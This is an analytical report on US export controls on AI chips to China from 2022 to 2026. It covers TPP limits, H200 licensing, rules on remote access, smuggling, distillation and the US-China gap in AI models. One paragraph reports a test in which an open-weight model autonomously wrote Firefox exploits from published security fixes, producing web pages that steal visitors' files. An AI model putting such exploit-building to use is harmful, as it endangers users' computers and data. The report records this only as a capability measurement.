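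Renting out chips in other countries would give Washington more control than selling them, because the operator can end a customer's access at any time. BIS had long allowed such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network.

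The rule of November 2026 largely closed that route. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H200s. An official who took the dependence argument seriously would have wanted to keep these customers, or at least to restrict them last. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to match the protections for remote access to those for physical shipments, while still promoting American technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes".

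### Older chips and the sliding scale

Selling only older chips resembles the "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan rejected in 2022. Lutnick and Trump both judged a chip by how far it was behind the best American one. Keeping a fixed lead also requires deciding how large it should be, and the gap they described kept changing. Lutnick ranked the H20 fourth in July 2025. In August Trump suggested he might allow a version of Blackwell, the current generation, with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. In December he approved the H200, one generation behind Blackwell.

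The January 2026 rule does not specify how far the chips sold to China should lag behind the newest ones. BIS restricted the relaxed policy to chips already on sale and set fixed ceilings, with no provision for raising them as technology improved. By November 2026 Nvidia had a backlog of orders for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If officials had been following a one-generation rule, they would have been preparing to release Blackwell to China as Rubin replaced it, but they left the ceilings unchanged.

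To win customers from Huawei, Nvidia has to offer a chip better than Huawei's best, however far that is from the American frontier. The dependence argument therefore does not call for a fixed lag. A government that wanted a rival dependent would always have to sell it chips better than its own, and raise the level as the rival improved, whereas a government with a maximum-lead goal would sell nothing better than the rival's own chips. Unlike the other four goals, dependence sets a minimum for what the United States should sell. Setting a maximum would require a second aim.

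### Replies from Congress and former officials

Much of the criticism came from the president's own party. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected to the H20 decision within days. In August 2025 he proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which China could buy only chips slightly better than those it makes in quantity. He thus accepted part of the dependence argument, since the chips would have to be good enough to compete with Huawei's, but his threshold would keep the gain to Chinese AI as small as possible.

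Twenty former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick on 28 July. They called the decision a strategic mistake and argued that the H20 was not outdated, because its fast memory makes it very good at running models. This is a sound reply to anyone who ranks chips by calculation speed alone. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said the revenue share would signal that American security principles were negotiable for a fee.

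Sullivan, who had left office by December 2025, objected to the H200 decision, arguing that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it. His objection is strongest, and the dependence argument weakest, if Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, because the extra chips would then add to China's computing power for AI rather than replace Huawei's.

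Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has tried to put limits into law. In 2025 he sponsored a bill to make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Congress left it out of that year's defence act, but the supply conditions in the January 2026 rule address the same concern. In July 2026 he got another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's draft of the next defence act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim also applied pressure, holding a news conference in September about Trump's meeting with President Xi, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports.

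On the other side, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to keep chip measures out of the defence act, arguing that they would harm the American chip industry.

### The position in December 2026

US rules still allow H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making them and no longer includes Chinese data-centre revenue in its forecast. The company changed course days after Huang stepped down in a scandal linked to a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia board member Harvey Jones said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

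*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule on data centres abroad as the first policy response to that scandal. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. In the same year, the head of BIS was reportedly hurrying H200 licences through while other parts of the government wrote a rule that keeps Chinese companies away from American chips, so it is hard to attribute a single aim to the administration.

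Congress may soon settle part of the question. On 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified before senators, Banks accused him in an interview of dismissing national security warnings (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). The same day Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed before going into the final text. They would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

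## Whether the chip limits follow the frontier

The main limit in the chip rules, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, has not changed since October 2022. Nvidia's best chip has become almost nine times as fast on that measure. From late 2023 to 2025, the chips China could legally buy fell further behind the frontier each year, which is consistent with the US government wanting the largest possible lead. But in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering licences for chips far above the limit, which does not fit that goal.

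### What China could buy and what Nvidia sold elsewhere

The table compares the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip that US rules let China buy with the fastest one Nvidia was delivering to other customers. The rows show the end of each year, with an extra row for 2023 because the rules changed so much that October. The last column shows how long before each row's date Nvidia had first sold a chip at least as fast as the one China could buy.

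| Date | Fastest chip allowed to China (TPP) | Nvidia's fastest chip (TPP) | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | A800 (4,992) | H100 (15,832) | 32% | 2 |
| 2023, before the October rule | H800 (15,832) | H100 (15,832) | 100% | 1 |
| End of 2023 | H20 (2,368) | H100 (15,832) | 15% | 3 |
| End of 2024 | H20 (2,368) | B200 (36,000) | 7% | 4 |
| End of 2025 | H20, with a licence (2,368) | B300 (54,000) | 4% | 5 |
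| December 2026 | H200, with a licence (15,832) | Rubin (140,000) | 11% | 4 |

The scores come from Nvidia's published speeds, excluding the "sparse" figures, which BIS does not count. The H100's score was calculated earlier from its 8-bit speed, and the 16-bit speed in Nvidia's datasheet gives the same result. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, according to Lockwood's hardware notes. Nvidia lists 4-bit speeds of 72,000 trillion operations a second for a server with eight B200s and 108,000 trillion for one with eight B300s. Dividing by eight and multiplying by four gives scores of 36,000 and 54,000 per chip. A single Rubin chip performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a score of 140,000, though Nvidia calls its Rubin figures preliminary.

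Some of these ratios depend heavily on the date. Nvidia was only starting to deliver the B200 at the end of 2024, and the H20's ratio would be 15 per cent if it were compared with the H200 instead. Early in 2026, Nvidia's finance chief said that production shipments of Rubin would begin in the second half of the year, Tom's Hardware reported. When BIS relaxed its policy in January, the best chip on sale was the B300, and the H200's ratio to it was 29 per cent.

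The table leaves out Nvidia's competitors. AMD's MI325X, which BIS treats like the H200, scores 20,800 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. That is 15 per cent of Rubin's score.

Nvidia's progress also looks faster on this measure than on some others, because a chip's highest score counts and Nvidia has put much of its recent effort into calculations on numbers with fewer bits. On 16-bit numbers alone, Rubin scores 64,000, and the H100 and H200 each score about 25 per cent of that. The gap in memory speed, which matters for running models, is also smaller than the gap in highest scores. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, 22 per cent of Rubin's 22,000.

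### How a fixed limit widens the gap

In October 2023, BIS made 4,800 a firm limit by removing the data-transfer condition that had let Nvidia sell China the H800. It also added a density test, which lowered the limit for most chips sold without notifying BIS. A data-centre chip scoring 2,400 or more could avoid both tiers of restriction only if its density was below 1.6, which takes more than 2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. The H20 has a little over 800. For a chip of ordinary size, the highest score allowed without notification was therefore just under 2,400, and the H20 scores 2,368. A company could sell a chip scoring almost 4,800 if it notified BIS and officials did not object.

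Once a limit is binding, officials can widen the gap between permitted chips and the frontier by leaving the limit unchanged while chipmakers release faster chips. The limit of 4,800 is 30 per cent of an H100's score, 13 per cent of a B200's, 9 per cent of a B300's and 3 per cent of Rubin's. The lag in time also grows. Nvidia first sold the A100, which scores just above the limit, in 2020, so a buyer restricted to slower chips was two years behind in 2022 and is six years behind in 2026.

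A government seeking the largest possible lead can set a numerical chip limit that doesn't mention the frontier. A government that wanted to keep China below a fixed level of chip technology would set the same limit, so the aim is hard to infer from the rule.

### Why the same limit does not hold capability fixed

Buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. A Chinese company needs 3.3 chips that score just under 4,800 to match the theoretical speed of one H100, and 29 to match one Rubin. It also needs the electricity to run the chips and the links to connect them.

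Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training operations) + *b*

where *k* describes how much a model gains from extra computation and *b* describes the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays the same while *b* rises by that amount, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of

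e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Over two years it falls by a factor of 6 × 6 = 36. In the example given earlier for the October 2023 rule, a developer needed 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model:

| Time | Operations needed for the same capability | Training time on 1,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 111 days |
| After one year | 2.0 × 10²³ | 19 days |
| After two years | 3.3 × 10²² | 3 days |

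The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain ranged from none to 50-fold across the three families. A 50-fold yearly gain would cut the operations needed by a factor of 2,500 in two years, but Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family that gave the highest figures. They also had too little data to check whether methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. A Chinese developer benefits only from methods that it discovers itself or that others publish or leak.

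Even a much slower gain would undermine a fixed limit. To hold a buyer with the same number of chips at the same level of AI capability, BIS would have had to cut its limit 36-fold within two years, from 4,800 to 133. That is far below the score of an ordinary gaming card, so no government could enforce such a limit without controlling most of the world's consumer electronics.

Better methods do not close the gap, however, because American developers benefit from them too. Suppose that in 2022 an American and a Chinese company each have 10,000 chips, the American one with H100s and the Chinese one with chips scoring 4,800. By the end of 2024 the American company has replaced its chips with B200s, and both companies have adopted methods 36 times as efficient. The Chinese company can now do the equivalent of 36 times as much training as before, and the American company 82 times as much. The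 Chinese company's models keep improving, but its computing power has gone from 30 per cent of its rival's to 13 per cent.

A limit on total computing power would solve the problem of buyers adding chips. BIS came close to one in its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, which has a threshold of 12 million TPP, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threshold is the same amount of computing power whichever chips the operator uses, and equals about 760 H200s or 86 Rubin chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in about 46 days. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, two years later a customer could use the same computing power to train an equally capable model in little more than a day.

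### What each goal predicts

As technology improves, the goals require officials to do different things with the limit. The last column gives an example for each, starting from a limit of 4,800 in October 2022.

| Goal | What should happen to the limit | Limit at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | Officials lower it as training methods improve | About 133 |
| Fixed lag of two years | Officials raise it as American chips improve | About 15,800 |
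| Maximum lead | Officials hold or lower it | 4,800 or less |
| Dependence | Officials keep it above the rival's own chips | Depends on Huawei |

The fixed-capability figure assumes that the buyer's number of chips stays constant. If the buyer can add more, the limit has to fall further. As an exception to the maximum-lead goal, officials can raise the limit up to the level of the best chip the rival can make in quantity, because refusing to sell chips no better than the rival's own gains little.

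If the controls aim to prevent certain end uses, the chip limit need not move in any particular direction. Officials would change it when they learned that some weapon or surveillance system needed a different kind of chip.

### The changes of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its limits. The score of the fastest data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell to China fell from 15,832 to 2,368 while American chips were improving, so the aim of the change was not a fixed lag. Tighter limits fit both the fixed-capability goal and the maximum-lead goal. BIS explained that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", which favours the fixed-capability goal because usefulness for a task is an absolute standard. But BIS did not mention that training methods were improving. It was mainly correcting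 a rule that had let through chips almost as good as the ones it restricted.

BIS also seems to have expected its new limits to stay fixed. It exempted slower gaming chips so that the limits would not, in future, "increasingly control" chips made for purposes other than data centres. That would be a risk only if chips improved while the limits stayed the same.

In December 2024, more than two years after the first rule, BIS left the limits on AI chips unchanged. If the limits followed the frontier with a two-year lag, BIS would have been ready by then to allow exports of the H100. A fixed-capability goal would have required it to cut the limits drastically or start limiting total computing power, and it did neither. Keeping the limits unchanged fits the maximum-lead goal, as does the new control on high-bandwidth memory, which made it harder for China to build better chips itself.

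BIS was able to write limits that change over time. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, it scheduled an eightfold increase in the allocations for approved data-centre operators, but it set no such schedule for China.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The government went further in April 2025, when it stopped sales of the H20. That decision fits either a maximum-lead or a fixed-capability goal, but officials reversed it within months.

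The January 2026 rule departed from the earlier pattern. As the law firm Fenwick points out, it did not change the limit at which a chip needs a licence. BIS instead changed how officials judge applications, raising to 21,000 the score at which they presume refusal.

Under the new policy, BIS had approved the export or transfer of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia shipped far fewer than were approved. If companies had delivered every approved chip, China would have received about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's whole output in 2026.

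Some increase in the limit would have been consistent with a maximum-lead goal, because Huawei's own chips had passed the old limit. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s implies an average score of about 9,300. The H200's score is 70 per cent higher, so the new policy gave China access to much better chips than it was typically making. The policy fits the fixed-capability goal even less well, because BIS raised the permitted speed even though each chip could already train a more capable model than before.

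A fixed lag correctly predicts the direction of the change, but not its size or timing. In the table at the start, the lag falls from two years to one, rises to five, then falls to four. No official has named any of these figures as a target. A fixed ratio fits slightly better, because the H200 had 29 per cent of the B300's score in January 2026, close to the 32 per cent that China had been allowed at the end of 2022. This may well be a coincidence. To keep the ratio near 30 per cent, officials would have needed to allow a chip scoring about 42,000 once Rubin was on sale.

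US officials show no sign of planning to loosen the chip limits as the frontier advances. On 20 November 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", ABC News reports. He was rejecting calls for tighter limits on older chips, but his remark does not suggest looser ones either.

The dependence argument fits the January change best, since the H200 is better than most of what Huawei makes. The argument does not explain the November rule on rented chips.

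BIS tied one number to the American market by capping a product's shipments to China at half of its American shipments. That cap depends on American purchases of the same chip, not on the frontier, and Americans will probably buy fewer H200s as newer chips replace them.

### Other explanations for unchanged numbers

Officials may leave a limit unchanged for reasons unrelated to their aims. Changing it takes work and agreement between several agencies, and companies design products and compliance systems around the existing limit. These reasons could explain a year or two without change, but they explain the whole period less well, because BIS rewrote its test for AI chips in 2023 and kept the figure of 4,800. At about that time, BIS was apparently also preparing to raise its limit for ordinary computers.

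Agreements with allies can also make a limit harder to update, since any change has to be negotiated again. This could apply to limits on chip-making machines, for which the United States depends on Japan and the Netherlands. It hardly applies to the limit on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced on its own and could change without foreign governments' consent.

Pressure from industry would push the limits up, or at least keep officials from lowering them. This may help explain why the H20 stayed legal to export throughout 2024, even though it was well suited to running AI models. Members of Congress were pressing for tighter controls over the same period. If neither side could change the limits, they may have stayed the same more because of a stalemate than because of a strategy.

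The case for industry influence is stronger in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had staff approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. This could reflect commercial pressure, but Kessler may also have been carrying out a policy the president had announced.

Another explanation is that officials choose limits to include or exclude particular products. The 2022 limit is just below the A100's score, and the density limit of 5.92 that BIS added in 2023 is just below the same chip's density of about 6.04, based on a die of 826 square millimetres. In 2026 BIS set its ceilings just above the specifications of a chip it wanted to allow, the MI325X. That chip scores 20,800 against a limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second against a limit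 of 6,500.

If so, officials based the limits on the chips on sale at the time and had no formula for updating them. This would explain why the limits stay still for years and then jump. It would also make the unchanged figure of 4,800 weaker evidence of a maximum-lead goal than the widening ratios suggest. But officials could see the ratios falling and let this continue for more than two years.

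The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never said which way the limits should move. In October 2023 it promised to keep reviewing its controls, including numerical limits that "over time may need to be reevaluated". It gave no timetable, unlike officials in 2000, who promised to review computer limits every six months. The only test it mentioned was whether changes would make the controls "more effective", which suggests tightening more than loosening. In January 2026 Kessler used similarly open language to defend loosening them, saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

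## What would count as success under each aim

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models that anyone can download are about three months behind the best American ones on general benchmarks, although China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. It has also largely stopped buying American chips. If US officials wanted to keep China below the level of the leading model of October 2023, they had failed by the end of 2024. The United States does have far more computing power than China, which counts as success if that was the aim. It is much harder to judge from public evidence whether the controls have prevented military uses.

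### Military uses prevented

Under an end-use aim, the controls succeed when a weapons laboratory abandons a simulation, runs it later or accepts a cruder answer. The best measure would be a list of affected projects and the delay to each, but no such list is public. Chinese military tenders and purchase records mostly show cases where the controls failed, because a laboratory that never got its chips has no purchase to record. The closest public estimate is Costello's, based on procurement records, that the Chinese military needed about a year to adapt to the controls.

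A year's delay would be a partial success, but the estimate covers the purchase of chips, and a laboratory could have spent that year working on machines it already owned. American intelligence agencies may know whether a warhead or missile programme fell behind, but they would probably keep that secret. They too would have to separate the effect of missing chips from the effects of shortages of staff, money or test data.

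### A level of ability not reached

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never said what level of AI ability it wanted to keep from China. A reasonable threshold is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which was still the leading model when BIS issued its rule that October.

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, 14 months after the rule. SemiAnalysis compared it with GPT-4o, an improved successor to GPT-4, by averaging four benchmarks on a scale where the best result of the period counts as 100. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1. On a separate scale that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives a late-2024 version of GPT-4o 129 points and the original GPT-4 126, so DeepSeek-V3 had probably passed GPT-4 too. Those two scores are close enough to leave some doubt, but DeepSeek's next models removed it:

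| Model | Country | Date | Epoch AI score | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 142 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 146 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek described its hardware in the technical report that came with V3. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. For each token, the model uses 37 billion of its parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

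6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Nvidia had designed the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100, to fit the 2022 limits. The second rule closed the loophole that DeepSeek-V3 exposed, but it left enough legal computing power to train a similar model. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US government's restriction of it in April 2025. Together they could calculate as fast as about 220,000 H100s, or 107 times as fast as DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. A developer using H20s would have needed nearly seven times as many chips as DeepSeek did, with more electricity and more connections, but could have bought them legally.

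A general score only roughly measures the dangerous abilities that worried BIS. Researchers have now directly tested one of them, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which BIS listed in 2023 among the uses of frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai has published for anyone to download. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 did this without human input for six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

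BIS could still choose a higher level that no Chinese model has reached. But if Chinese models stay only months behind American ones, they will soon reach any level that American models have already reached.

### Months behind the leading models

Success at a frontier-relative goal should be measured by the gap itself. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and looks for the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

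On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling online access to the model since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days. The gap grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, so any single measurement depends partly on its date.

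Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released from January 2026 onward trailed closed ones by an average of four months, compared with its earlier figure of three months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, the top-scoring open-weight model, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

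Under a fixed-lag goal, an official could compare these figures with a target, but the US government never published one for China. The closest equivalent is for friendly countries, where BIS intended to keep approved data centres 12 months behind the largest clusters. Chinese models are less than 12 months behind the frontier, though BIS's target was for computing power. The maximum-lead goal is even harder to test, because a three-month lead could be a failure or the largest lead that anyone could have kept.

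### What comparing open and closed models leaves out

All these studies compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison between China and the United States. American companies publish open models too, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. If the best Chinese model were closed, China would be closer to the frontier than the studies suggest. This made little difference in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's scale, slightly below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, published the same day.

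Unreleased models are a bigger omission. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. American companies have also held models back for safety reasons. Parrack (2026) mentions in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI cancelled a release that autumn. Holding a model back shrinks the measured gap even if Chinese developers have made no progress.

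The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and puts open models eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, but four to six months behind on those with public ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so eight to ten months is probably closer to the gap in ordinary use.

Cyber scores can also understate what a developer's models can do. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The company, and any government that could compel it to help, may have a more dangerous version than the one outsiders can test.

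These uncertainties explain why informed people give different estimates of the American lead. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, two to three times Raschka's figure.

### Share of the world's computing power

The controls' best result is in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

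The gap appears to be widening. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are slower models. A limit on the speed of individual chips should produce this result.

Other estimates of the Chinese share are somewhat higher, partly because they count different things:

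- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 per cent of the 20 million it cites for the leading chip designers' total output. It includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

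Since the methods differ, the drop from 15 to 10 per cent is no evidence that China's share has fallen.

BIS has stated one aim that can be tested with these figures. In January 2026 it said it wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing did not exceed American capabilities or supply capacity. By that standard the United States is succeeding easily, with about seven times as much computing power as China on Epoch AI's figures and nine times on Parrack's.

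Parrack argues that the real American advantage is computing power, because it determines how many AI systems a country can run, as well as how effectively it can train them. Even if both countries' models were equally capable, the United States could run several AI systems for defence for every one that China used to attack. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they test one copy of a model at a time.

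But a country's share of computing power doesn't show how much any one developer has. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, a much smaller gap than the one between the two countries. He thinks this makes the American laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments at once brings diminishing returns. This helps explain how Chinese companies can stay only a few months behind with so few chips. They need enough for one leading model, and a tenth of the world's supply is plenty for that.

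A steady share also allows rapid growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China keeps getting a tenth of those additions, it too will add 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and its developers can train steadily more capable models. An official with a maximum-lead goal could be fairly satisfied with that, but one with a fixed-capability goal would see the controls failing by more every year.

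### Continued purchases of American chips

Under the dependence argument, the policy succeeds if American chips, sold with US permission, supply a large part of China's new computing power every year. Before April 2025 they supplied much of it, as the H20 imports show. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China, but Beijing refused most deliveries and Nvidia gave up selling the chip there in November. By this measure the policy is failing, mainly because of Beijing's decisions.

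American chips smuggled into China make success harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or three times the legal H20 imports. Chinese developers who use those chips still depend on Nvidia's software, as supporters of the dependence argument would want. But Washington has to catch the smugglers to cut off this supply, because it can't do so by refusing a licence.

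### How far smuggling explains the record

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach 660,000. The first starts with court cases and press reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, and the combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what proportion of the smuggling has been detected, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

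The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's total but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to Chinese developers but has little effect on the balance between the two countries. If a count put China's share of the world total at 10 per cent and missed every smuggled chip, the corrected share would be only about 13 per cent.

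A model trained on smuggled chips suggests that the government should enforce its limits better, while one trained on chips the government chose to allow suggests that the limits were in the wrong place. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on chips that were allowed.

### Training on American models' outputs

Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this over an ordinary internet connection, so a chip limit does not prevent it. If distillation explains most of China's progress, the gap in months measures how quickly Chinese companies can copy American models and is a poor guide to what China could build alone. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by distilling models, stealing their parameters or copying secret methods.

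The events of autumn 2026 offered an imperfect test. The American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, three US security agencies took up the issue, and Chinese laboratories released no major models for about two months. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) sees the release as the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot had earlier attributed the improvement in Kimi K3, the previous version, to its own design work.

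The timing counts against the strongest version of the accusation, but it is weak evidence against a milder one. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and K3 came out before the defences improved, so K3.1 Pro would have kept anything K3 had learned from the outputs of American models.

### What would have happened without the controls

Judging whether the controls caused any of these gaps requires knowing how large the gaps would have been without them. Suppose Chinese models would have caught up with American ones by 2026 if their developers could have bought any chip. A three-month gap would then be a modest achievement. If the gap would have been three months anyway, the controls achieved nothing on this measure and cost American companies sales.

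Chinese firms' lower revenue is one reason to doubt that the controls explain the whole difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But the controls may be partly responsible for the low revenue, because a company short of chips can serve fewer customers.

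Parrack's rough estimate suggests how much the controls could have slowed research. It finds that a 3.5 to 1 advantage in computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, so research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If that holds more generally, a laboratory that the controls left with a quarter of the chips it would have bought does research at about half the speed. That is a large effect, though developers can offset some of it by using methods that others publish.

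Timing also makes success harder to judge. Chips last for years, so Chinese developers were still using H800s well after BIS restricted them, and models from 2024 are weak evidence of the 2023 rule's full effect. If the controls strengthen Huawei, as critics argue, they will look more successful in the first years than later.

### What officials have offered as evidence

BIS did not say how it would measure the success of any of its four packages of rules. When officials had to defend the controls, they used different measures. In September 2023, after Huawei had put an advanced Chinese-made chip in a phone, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". She was judging the controls by how many advanced chips China could make, since it could evidently make some.

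In December 2024, BIS named slowing China's AI development as a primary objective. That same month, Raimondo told *The Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She thought American innovation mattered more.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later projected that Huawei would ship four times that number, partly by using its stockpile of foreign-made parts. Also in June, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind, and used that estimate to argue for more American exports and against heavy restrictions on them. His estimate was close to what Raschka and Epoch AI measured in 2026.

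Government auditors have not filled the gap. GAO had already criticized undefined terms in the export limits on computers when, in 2002, it urged the Commerce Department to do the analysis needed for a sound policy on chip-making equipment. GAO's December 2024 report on the new chip rules dealt mainly with how the department had introduced them and helped companies comply.
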